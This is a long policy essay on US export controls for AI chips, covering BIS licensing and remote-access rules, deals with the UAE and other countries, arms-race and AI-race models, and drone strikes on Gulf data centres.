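An American loan can help a foreign buyer pay for chips, but the buyer may also need an American licence to receive them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, grants or refuses these licences, which are the closest thing to a legal limit on how much compute other countries can hold. Since 19 November 2026, BIS has also claimed some authority over who may rent time on American chips abroad.

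### Why Washington can license chips made in Taiwan

TSMC makes most of Nvidia's best chips in Taiwan, and a server full of them can travel from Asia to the Gulf without entering the United States. US export rules still apply to it under the "foreign direct product rule", which covers products made abroad if they depend in certain ways on American technology, software or equipment. Advanced chips do, because engineers design them with software from a few mostly American companies, and factories rely on machines from American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers.

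US export controls still apply to a chip after a foreign manufacturer puts it into a board or a server (National Law Review, 2026). In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security claimed jurisdiction over more foreign-made items and revised its controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024).

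Companies that break the rules can face large penalties. The German company Bosch sold Huawei about $72 million of sensors and car software made outside the United States. In June 2026 Bosch agreed to a $36 million penalty, half the value of the sales, even though it had reported itself, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making machines, paid $252 million for sending machines to China through its South Korean subsidiary, twice the machines' value.

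No leading foreign chipmaker can ignore American law, because each needs American machines, spare parts and customers. The United States also depends on its allies for this power, since some of the essential machines are Dutch or Japanese. According to an amendment proposed to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, "the United States and its allies" lead in advanced chips and in the equipment and software for making them.

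### The Diffusion Rule and the draft that followed it

BIS first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, it extended the restriction to companies headquartered in China or with a Chinese parent, wherever they operated. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and controlled the export of some model weights. A small buyer could still have imported the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

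Exporters were to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it later.

In March 2026, Reuters saw a draft of replacement rules, and the Indian Express carried its report as *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*. Even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could have needed a licence, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that stopped them from joining a larger cluster. Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed their government to give assurances to Washington. For up to 200,000, American officials might have visited the site. For more than that, the buyer's country might have had to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees.

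Saif Khan, a former Biden official at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the draft could help stop chips from reaching China. But he thought its worldwide scope suggested the administration wanted leverage over allies rather than security. The Commerce Department confirmed it was debating new rules and said it wanted to follow the example of its deals with Saudi Arabia and the UAE, both of which had agreed to invest in the United States.

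The draft did not become the replacement. According to the law firms' summaries, the rule BIS issued in November has no tiers based on order size and does not require investment in American data centres. It also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights. The US government therefore still restricts chips but has dropped its specific licence requirement for weights.

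### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The November rule requires a licence when a supplier knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere outside the United States that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. Restricted companies are those with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

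BIS calculates a chip's TPP by doubling the number of multiply-accumulate operations (a multiplication followed by an addition) the chip can do each second, in trillions, and multiplying the result by the length in bits of the numbers involved. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion of these operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. Some sources give 15,824 because they round the speed down. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 757.96, so the 758th H100 takes a data centre over the limit.

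The table gives the number of chips needed to exceed the limit, as calculated in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This limit is low. A site with 758 H100s draws about one megawatt, including cooling, whereas BIS told exporters in May 2025 guidance to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The limit is also less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a small buyer import each year, although that allowance covered a customer's purchases and the new limit covers restricted companies' access.

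A Chinese company could still train a model the size of South Korea's A.X K1 while staying below the limit. This would take 757 H200s about 100 to 150 days if they worked as efficiently as the larger cluster that trained A.X K1. But OpenAI was using more than 2,000 times as much compute at the end of 2025, so nobody could compete with the leading developers from one such data centre.

The limit will affect more data centres over time unless BIS raises it. Epoch AI puts the cost of a complete Blackwell cluster at $50,000 a chip, so a cluster of 334 B200s costs about $17 million. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, the same compute will cost about $5 million in three years, and many ordinary data centres will have that much.

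### When the licence follows the user

Before November, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could often rent them in another country. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, partly because data centres there served Chinese customers. BIS had advised that supplying computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the provider did not send the customer any goods, software or technology.

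A licence for a shipment requires one decision, when the chip leaves, but a licence that depends on use has to cover everything that happens to the chip afterwards, since a data centre can change its customers quickly. BIS therefore treats a change to a restricted use as a new transfer that needs its own authorisation. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that anyone who possesses the chips can be liable, including an operator that had no part in importing them.

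Chip sellers must now obtain a data centre's checks on its own customers, including who owns or controls each one. If the data centre refuses to provide these checks, BIS presumes that the seller knew about a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. The rule also applies when a tenant from an unrestricted country trains models for a Chinese company. BIS adds together the compute of data centres that pool it, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work among several sites.

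BIS says that part of this was already illegal. Its 2023 restriction covered chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS now interprets those words to include a data centre in which such a company uses more than half of the compute. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS has advised companies that broke the restriction to report themselves. The table shows how both tests apply to a data centre in Japan with one Chinese tenant.

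| H100s in the data centre | H100s the tenant rents | Over 12 million TPP? | Over half of the compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 600 | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 400 | No | No |

Only the tenant in the last row is clearly free of both requirements. Data centres already over the new limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to keep those customers. An exception covers systems that only rank or recommend products and content, so a Chinese shopping app could still rent chips abroad to choose what its users see, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement.

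The rule does not apply to data centres in the United States, because chips that stay there have not been exported. Under this rule, a Chinese company could rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without a licence but would need one to rent them in Norway. The American government can watch a data centre in Virginia more easily than one in Norway, but the exemption gives Chinese customers a reason to pay for compute in the United States.

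The legal basis for the rule is uncertain. Congress considered a Remote Access Security Act, which BIS supported, that would have given BIS explicit power over cloud computing. The bill has not become law, and WilmerHale notes that BIS is now claiming much of that power without it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes BIS's claims about past rentals as contestable. BIS attributed the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as evidence that officials disagreed over whether to issue it.

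The rule reduces what a country gains from having chips on its soil. A government that owns the building, the power station and every server may still need American permission to rent even a small part of the servers to a Chinese company. Most operators will probably refuse such customers rather than apply, because BIS reviews applications case by case and a violation could prevent them from getting more chips.

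### Five countries, the Emirates and the price of access

Exports of advanced chips to about 40 countries already required licences, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The November rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. BIS can add more countries, and it considers how well each one enforces its own export controls and how closely it cooperates with American officials. A government can therefore improve its companies' chances of getting chips by policing those companies.

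One case behind these fears involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials are scrutinising. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. At $50,000 each, $12 billion would buy about 240,000 Blackwell chips.

Companies with American headquarters or an American parent do not need the new destination licence in the five countries, as long as their suppliers send BIS monthly reports on the chips. Amazon can therefore import chips into Malaysia without one, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply and wait. The Indonesian company Zankore, which borrowed $3.1 billion from banks for AI chips, would need a licence for further deliveries unless it has an American parent. The exemption covers only imports, so Amazon would still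 need the data-centre licence if it rented more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company.

The five governments have reasons to cooperate, though they may not like this arrangement. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that Commerce may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026).

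The UAE has done better than the five. In July 2026, the Commerce Department removed it from two groups of countries that face tighter controls and put it in one for close partners. The Emirati government and approved companies can now receive AI chips without individual licences. These companies include G42, its subsidiary Core42 and American firms operating there, such as Amazon and xAI, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). The announcement cited the UAE's support during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran and its commitment to match its own build-up with investment in American data centres.

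The November rule then imposed a licence requirement on the UAE, except for deals that involve only approved entities. BIS probably had to do this because the UAE's promotion in July had taken it out of a group of countries that need licences for advanced chips. Without a separate requirement, any company in the UAE could have bought them freely. Washington can change the list of approved entities.

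Even China can buy some chips under certain conditions. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to Chinese buyers case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The chips must pass independent testing in the United States, where they would presumably incur a 25% import tariff, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

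According to the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number sent to American customers, so China can get at most a third of the two countries' combined total. The limit would be lower if BIS counts only current shipments rather than everything sold since the chip's launch, because American buyers have largely moved on to newer chips.

The table lists what Washington offers and what it asks in return.

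| Buyer | What Washington allows | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Approved buyers in the UAE | Advanced chips without individual licences | Matching investment in US data centres, protection against diversion |
| Saudi Arabia | Advanced chips under licence | Government assurances, investment in the United States |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Advanced chips under licence, or without one for American-owned recipients | Effective export controls, cooperation with BIS |
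| China | Older chips such as the H200, case by case | Testing in the United States, limits on numbers, checks on remote users |

Under these terms, the United States trades access to chips as well as protecting it, and these aims can conflict. If a country earns better access by investing in American data centres, the investment gives BIS no evidence of whether its companies will resell chips to China. On the day it released the November rule, Commerce also named the 33 groups of companies that it wants to sell American AI systems abroad.

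### What oil concessions can and cannot explain

In the first half of the twentieth century, American and British oil companies held concessions that gave them exclusive rights over large areas of land in the Middle East. Yew and colleagues argue that countries buying "sovereign AI" risk a similar loss of control, because the supplier understands the system and sets the terms of its use.

Yew and colleagues see a parallel between the "sovereignty controls", such as encryption, that American cloud companies sell abroad and the royalty formulas of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, which later became BP. The company answered disputes with the Iranian government by offering complicated formulas that let Iran bargain over the numbers but kept larger questions about who should control the oil out of the negotiations. Sovereignty controls can similarly reassure a customer while leaving its data within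 reach of the US government.

Yew and colleagues' strongest point concerns skills. Oil-producing countries still depended on foreign experts after taking over their oil, because local staff had mostly learned to operate particular suppliers' machinery while engineering and research stayed abroad. Nvidia has trained over 100,000 AI developers in India, which could make India more independent or create a large workforce that knows only Nvidia's tools. They suggest that governments measure how much of the training would still be useful with another company's equipment. They also warn that software licences can tie customers to Nvidia. Using NeMo, Nvidia's software for building AI models, in a working product requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per GPU per year. At that list price, licences for a machine the size of Britain's Isambard-AI would cost nearly $25 million a year.

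They admit that the comparison is imperfect, because AI companies bring the technology with them instead of coming for a local resource, but argue that these companies still take land, electricity and data from their hosts, and that the language of partnership can hide this. That is a fair reply, but Iraq had much more bargaining power than most countries that want a data centre. It could offer oil that a company could not find at home, while they are offering land and power that many other countries also have.

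The concession comparison also focuses on companies and host governments, while for chips the seller's own government is just as important. Nvidia may want to honour a contract with a Brazilian company, but it cannot ship the chips if BIS refuses a licence.

### Could a state take over a data centre?

Host governments eventually won much better terms from the oil companies. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a company invests, it can go elsewhere, so the host offers low taxes and other generous terms. Once the company has drilled wells and built pipelines, it cannot take them away. The host can then raise taxes, demand a share of the company or nationalise it, and the company will usually accept worse terms rather than abandon what it has built.

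The bargain did not always shift smoothly. When Iran nationalised its oil in 1951, the British company withdrew its staff and organised a boycott, and Iranian exports almost stopped. Saudi Arabia took over Aramco gradually between 1973 and 1980 and kept the American companies as buyers and contractors. A government that took over an oil field needed technicians and customers, but the oil stayed valuable while the government looked for them.

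A government could physically seize a data centre as easily as an oil field, and the chips would keep working, but they would lose value quickly. Suppose a state seized 100,000 new chips and could not replace any that failed. If 5% failed each year, about 86,000 would be left after three years. At Epoch AI's average rate of improvement, each of those would have lost 70% of its replacement value, so the state would have about a quarter of the value it had seized.

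The country would also struggle to get newer chips. Nvidia would stop selling to it, and BIS could refuse licences for chips from any other manufacturer that depends on American technology, including chips made in Taiwan or South Korea. It would gradually lose access to the supplier's spare parts, software updates and engineers who know how to run a large cluster. Smugglers could supply some chips, but at a higher price and probably not in the hundreds of thousands.

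In August 2025, BIS ended an arrangement that let some foreign companies send American equipment to their chip factories in China without licences. It said it would license what those factories needed to keep operating, but not to expand or upgrade. BIS might treat a government that seized a data centre more harshly, but even if it blocked only expansion and upgrades, the site would be outdated within a few years.

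Vernon's bargain therefore restarts with each generation of chips. The host is strongest just after a delivery, when the new equipment is on its soil, and weakens as the chips age and it needs the next order. An oil company could not regain its influence this way, because a producing well does not need replacing every five years.

The host country may still gain bargaining power over the parts of a data centre that last. A company that has spent billions on buildings, substations and cooling cannot move them, and it depends on the host for electricity. The host can raise power prices or taxes, or require the operator to give local users priority in an emergency. These demands are much more likely to succeed than nationalisation, provided that they cost the operator less than leaving would. American law also limits what the host can demand. For example, the operator might need a licence to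 give compute to a Chinese company at the host's request.

Unlike a seized oil field, a seized data centre could also contain the weights of a leading model. If the government copied them, it could use the model for as long as it had chips to run it. But operators can encrypt the weights and erase them remotely, so a government could not count on getting them. The weights would also soon lose much of their value, because open-weight models trail the best ones by only months.

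Chinese chips are the most obvious way around these limits. If Huawei could replace a seized cluster with something nearly as good, BIS's threat would lose much of its force. BIS has tried to block this route too, warning in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked violating US export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. But Huawei's home market doesn't depend on American approval, and a government that had already broken with Washington would have little reason to obey the warning.

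### Do controls work, or push buyers to China?

Supporters of controls can cite the many Chinese companies that rented the best chips in South-East Asia when they could no longer buy them. These companies would have had little reason to pay for Nvidia's chips in Malaysia if Chinese chips had been just as good and plentiful. Liu Yunjie of the Chinese Academy of Engineering also concedes that China is still catching up in advanced chips. China's small share of the world's AI cluster performance, about 15% in May 2025, also supports the case for controls, although it must be partly due to American companies' greater spending.

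The controls worked less well in practice than intended, because Chinese companies could rent much of the computing power the rules were meant to deny them. Chinese developers have also kept releasing strong models. In early 2026, the best open-weight models, several of them Chinese, were roughly four to six months behind the best models overall. The controls may have made Chinese models more expensive to build or limited how many people can use them, but they have not kept China from building them.

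Critics argue that export controls create the competitor they are meant to hold back, by giving Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia. The Trump administration accepts part of this argument. When it opened H200 sales to China, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. China's plan to require at least 80% domestic technology in its new data centres fits the critics' account. However, the Chinese government wanted to depend less on foreign chips long before 2022, so it might have set a similar target without the controls.

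If Huawei could make more chips but lacks customers, every Chinese company that loses its Nvidia compute in Malaysia helps Huawei grow. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, the extra demand mostly raises prices, and controls on chip-making machines keep output down. The second case seems more likely in the short run, given how much China is spending on data centres. Over several years, though, higher prices and guaranteed sales would also pay for new factories and better designs, which is the critics' main worry.

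There is little evidence that controls are driving away buyers outside China. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips, and the government withdrew the statement within days. Malaysia evidently saw some appeal in a Chinese supplier but valued its access to American technology more. The November rule makes the choice between American and Chinese suppliers a little harder for the five countries, since their companies now need a licence that their American competitors don't. Few buyers will have reason to switch if BIS approves most applications within weeks, but Brazilian or Indonesian companies left waiting for a year may buy from Huawei even if its chips are worse.

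## How one state's build-up prompts another's

The United States restricts chip exports because it fears what China could do with more compute. China has reacted by planning data centres that use mostly domestic technology, which American officials can take as a reason to tighten the restrictions. Each government can honestly describe its own measures as defensive. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz coined in 1950. One state acts to make itself safer, another can't be sure that the purpose is defensive and responds in kind, and both spend more without becoming safer.

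### When compute creates the dilemma

In 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that a security dilemma is severe when states find it hard to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones and attacking is easier than defending.

Rivals find it very hard to tell whether a state's compute is meant for attack or defence. Satellite images of a new data centre and its power lines let a rival estimate its capacity, but they can't show whether the chips are translating documents or searching for flaws in foreign software. The owner can also switch between the two overnight.

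It is less clear that compute favours attackers. Epoch AI found that a model could turn published Firefox fixes into attacks before users installed them, which suggests that it sometimes does. But software companies can run the same models on their own code before they release it, and a company with more compute can check more code. The balance between attackers and defenders probably differs from one field to another.

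Governments may also buy chips because other governments are buying them, even if they don't fear an attack. Chips are scarce, so a large order from one country can push another further back in Nvidia's queue. This kind of buying looks just like an arms race in the purchase figures, but it should fade once factories catch up with demand.

### Richardson's arms-race equations

The best-known mathematical model of an arms race comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who drove ambulances in the First World War. He let x and y stand for the armament levels of two countries and assumed that they change as follows:

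dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

Here a and b measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's weapons, and m and n measure how much the expense and fatigue of keeping up armaments slow its own build-up. The constants g and h represent each country's grievances, and are negative for a country that is content.

The levels stop changing when both right-hand sides equal zero, which happens at x = (ng + ah)/(mn − ab) and y = (mh + bg)/(mn − ab). The countries settle at those levels only if mn is greater than ab, meaning the brakes outweigh the reactions. If ab is greater and both countries have grievances, their armaments grow without limit.

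If the two countries are identical, the formula reduces to g/(m − a). When m and g both equal 1, a reaction (a) of 0.5 gives each country a level of 2, and a reaction of 0.9 gives each 10. The table shows how two such countries would build up from zero, with time measured in years.

| Reaction a | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 1.84 | 1.99 | 2 |
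| 0.9 | 0.95 | 3.93 | 6.32 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 6.49 | 17.18 | None, growth continues |

After one year, an observer could hardly distinguish the race that will settle at 10 from the one that will never settle. In the race that settles at 10, only a tenth of each side's effort comes from its own grievance, and the rest is a response to the other side. Richardson suspected that people often mistake defensiveness for aggression.

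He tested the equations on the years before the First World War, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, reproduces his figures. The four countries' combined defence budgets rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. If both sides react equally strongly, plotting each year's increase against the total should give a straight line, and it very nearly does. The slope implies that a exceeded m by about 0.73 a year, which means the race was unstable. However, the line is based on four points from one race, and many self-reinforcing processes would produce a similar line.

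Richardson also considered countries that react only to the gap between them, so that ay becomes a(y − x). In that version, the build-up always settles. With m and g equal to 1, identical countries stop at a level of 1 however strongly they react, because once they are equal, neither has a gap to close. He thought this version was incomplete, since arms races do happen. But many governments say they want to catch up in AI, and if they mean it literally, their build-ups should level off.

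### What the equations leave out

The equations represent two governments but leave out companies, which is their greatest weakness when applied to compute. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend over $700 billion in 2026, mostly because they think customers will pay for the results.

Suppose companies in one country add a constant 1 to the growth of its compute each year, without hostile intent, and the other country treats every chip on its rival's soil as a threat. With a reaction of 0.5, the country with the companies settles at 3.3 instead of 2, and its rival rises from 2 to 2.7. With a reaction of 0.9, they settle at 15.3 and 14.7 respectively, instead of 10. Private investment could therefore drive a race between states that neither government chose. The effect would be smaller if the rival discounted private chips, but it has some reason to count them, because governments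 have legal power over the companies that own them.

Profit also weakens the brake, m, because a rented chip may pay for itself, whereas taxpayers bear the whole cost of a warship. If m falls from 1 to 0.95 and the reaction stays at 0.9, the final level doubles from 10 to 20. The brake would strengthen again if revenue disappointed investors and companies cut their spending.

Richardson counted trade as a form of cooperation and subtracted it from military spending. Chips don't fit that scheme well. When Nvidia sells H200s to China, the sale may improve relations, but it also increases China's compute, which is what worries Washington. The countries in his equations also don't think ahead or negotiate, and he described the result as what people would do if they did not stop to think.

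### Trading safety for speed

A race can also affect how carefully developers work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can improve its chances by cutting safety. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

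A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The expected loss is ε/n, because the cut makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If that is more than 1, the teams choose full safety.

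Armstrong and colleagues repeat the analysis for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with μ = 2, so capability can vary twice as much as safety.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
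| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

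Information about rivals' progress raises the risk because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can also make it harder to build the trust and reach the agreements that could reduce enmity.

In one model of an AI race where every team's capability is public, the winner's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a lead of 0.8 means a 20% risk of disaster and a lead of 0.3 means a 70% risk. In this model, a build-up by the second-place country raises the risk, while one by the leader lowers it. Supporters of export controls could use this to argue that a large American lead leaves time for caution. But several companies in the leading country are racing one another, so a national lead may not make any of them feel secure.

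The model probably exaggerates the danger from the many smaller national programmes. It draws every team's capability from the same range, but most government-backed projects that train AI models from scratch are far behind. A team with no chance of coming close gives the leader no reason to hurry. The model also assumes that a single winner takes nearly everything, but open-weight AI models have followed the best ones by months. This suggests that many teams can succeed, though that could change if a leading system became able to improve itself quickly.

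### A model in which rivals do damage

In Richardson's equations, a country can change only its own stock of arms. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes a contest in which each state also tries to reduce what the other has.

One model of national compute growth is a diagram of causes and effects on three scales: the cabinet of chips, the data centre and the country's total compute. Growth uses up chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. A shortage of any of them prompts investment, and the new supply arrives after a delay. If the state doesn't invest, or the delay is too long, growth stalls. The delays differ between resources, so a country can have plenty of chips and no electricity to run them. The model predicts that growth will be fast at first, then slow as domestic resources run short, although foreign resources can prolong it.

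A government can increase its supply of the inputs to AI by building power stations, training engineers or securing chips. An adversary can reduce that supply with drones, cyberattacks, economic pressure or propaganda that inflames local opposition to data centres. The adversary would presumably do the most damage by attacking whichever input was already scarce.

Clancy and Naugle also propose a measure of AI sovereignty, which is the compute a country controls divided by all the compute it can use. Control is hard to define for a cluster like Stargate UAE, which has an Emirati site and American operators. The ratio can also rise when a country loses compute. If foreign suppliers cut off a country that controls 20 units and rents 80 abroad, its sovereignty rises from 0.2 to 1 while its usable compute falls by four-fifths. Clancy and Naugle therefore measure national power separately, by total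 compute and by the number of leading models a country has in recent generations.

Nobody has tested Clancy and Naugle's model. Its coefficients have not been estimated, its growth curves are hypothetical, and the simulation that would show whether the system stabilizes or keeps escalating has not been run. The model assumes that AI becomes an instrument of national power and that states will compete over it, so it can't be evidence for either claim. It also leaves out improvements in efficiency, which have been large. It is mainly useful as a list of what a rival might attack. Iran attacked one item on the list while Clancy and Naugle were still writing.

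### The attacks on Gulf data centres

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March, drones hit data centres run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS first said that "objects" had caused sparks and fire at one site in the UAE, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*. It confirmed the drone strikes the next day (Rajan 2026, *Amazon's cloud unit says drone strikes damaged UAE and Bahrain facilities*, Reuters).

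AWS said that drones directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Clancy and Naugle attribute the Bahrain damage to debris from a downed drone. According to the company's statement in *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), the strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from the fire-fighting caused further damage. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain facilities again later that month. *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* (Nation Thailand) cites a Reuters report that the UAE strike was the first known case of military action disrupting a big American technology company's data centre.

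The immediate effects were limited, partly because AWS spreads each region over at least three groups of data centres that can take over from one another. Mike Chapple, who teaches IT at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that losing several data centres in one group could leave too little capacity for the work. AWS warned in March of a prolonged recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), and its services in the region were still disrupted in September.

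None of this shows that the UAE's build-up provoked Iran. The war had other causes, and the facilities belonged to a general cloud provider rather than a national AI programme. Iran seems to have chosen them because they were American and easy to reach. Later threats targeted AI more directly. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

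Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened the region's data centres, AI facilities and cables in October, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). At the end of November he told CNN that attacking them could set off the "greatest economic crisis of the century" (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). He argued that the sites matter to American investors. He was treating data centres much as refineries were treated in earlier wars, as expensive assets whose loss would hurt an enemy's economy. His prediction is surely exaggerated, since most of the world's compute is in the United States.

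The attacks changed the UAE's plans, six unnamed people told Reuters. The 5-gigawatt campus will probably become a network of data centres across the country, according to the story, which The Straits Times carried in September. Officials were considering putting buildings underground and keeping the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Other likely measures included interceptors for drones and missiles, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and spare power and cooling. The first gigawatt was to go ahead at its present site with some added protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost.

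Every additional site needs its own grid connection, cooling and backup power, and The National reports that splitting clusters can slow down large training runs. The slowdown matters much less to a government than to a company training the biggest models. A single 500-megawatt site could power about 380,000 H100s, nearly 250 times as many chips as the largest cluster SK Telecom's consortium used for A.X K1. Inference is easier to spread out than training because each site can run its own copy of a model.

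Dispersing data centres does little to protect the cables and substations that connect them. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cyber security, said in November that these also need protection, and that data centres must be secure "as sovereign assets" from the start of the design, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026).

These precautions could produce a security dilemma. A data centre inside a mountain, with military files and missile interceptors, is safer than one in the open desert. But it also looks much more like a military base to a neighbour, and a planner in Tehran might treat it as one.

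### Ding's case for diffusion

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the power a country gains from technologies with many uses, such as electricity or computers, depends on how widely it spreads them through its economy, not on whether it has the most advanced technology. Spreading them takes decades and depends on large numbers of ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant inventors.

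In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this largely to a broad supply of mechanical engineers, who made it possible for machine tools and standardised parts to spread through American industry. In the 1980s, Japan made most of the world's memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that Japan fell short because computers spread more widely through the economy in the United States, where universities trained many more people in software.

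A country can gain more from wide use of an older AI model than from narrower use of the newest one. Suppose the newest model makes the firms that use it 10% more productive, and a model six months older makes them 9% more productive. If firms producing 20% of one country's output use the newest model, that country's output rises by 2%. If firms producing 40% of another country's output use the older model, its output rises by 3.6%.

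If Ding is right, a government has less reason to match a rival's largest cluster, and Richardson's coefficient *a* should be small. The government would gain more from training workers and helping firms adopt existing AI. Firms would still need inference chips to use AI, but capacity that people use would matter more than capacity that raises a country's ranking.

Two objections seem serious to me in different ways.

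Ding is writing about economic power over decades, but an intelligence agency with a better tool for finding software flaws can benefit within weeks. Also, unlike electricity, AI already helps engineers build better versions of itself. If that process became fast enough, a small lead could grow too quickly for others to catch up by adopting older models. So far, open-weight models lag the best models only briefly, which supports Ding because most countries can get nearly the best technology without leading.

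### Whether governments cite each other's build-ups

The American government openly justifies its AI build-up by pointing to foreign competition. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by describing a race for global dominance in AI, and it contrasts stagnant American power capacity with China's rapid expansion of its grid. China's national AI plan of 2017 called the technology a new focus of international competition and set the goal of leading the world by 2030. Britain's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) warns that the country risks falling behind the United States and China, although the British government does not expect to match either.

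China's more recent policy is closer to Ding's advice. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China is still pursuing its computing targets too, so it doesn't seem to regard diffusion and accumulation as alternatives.

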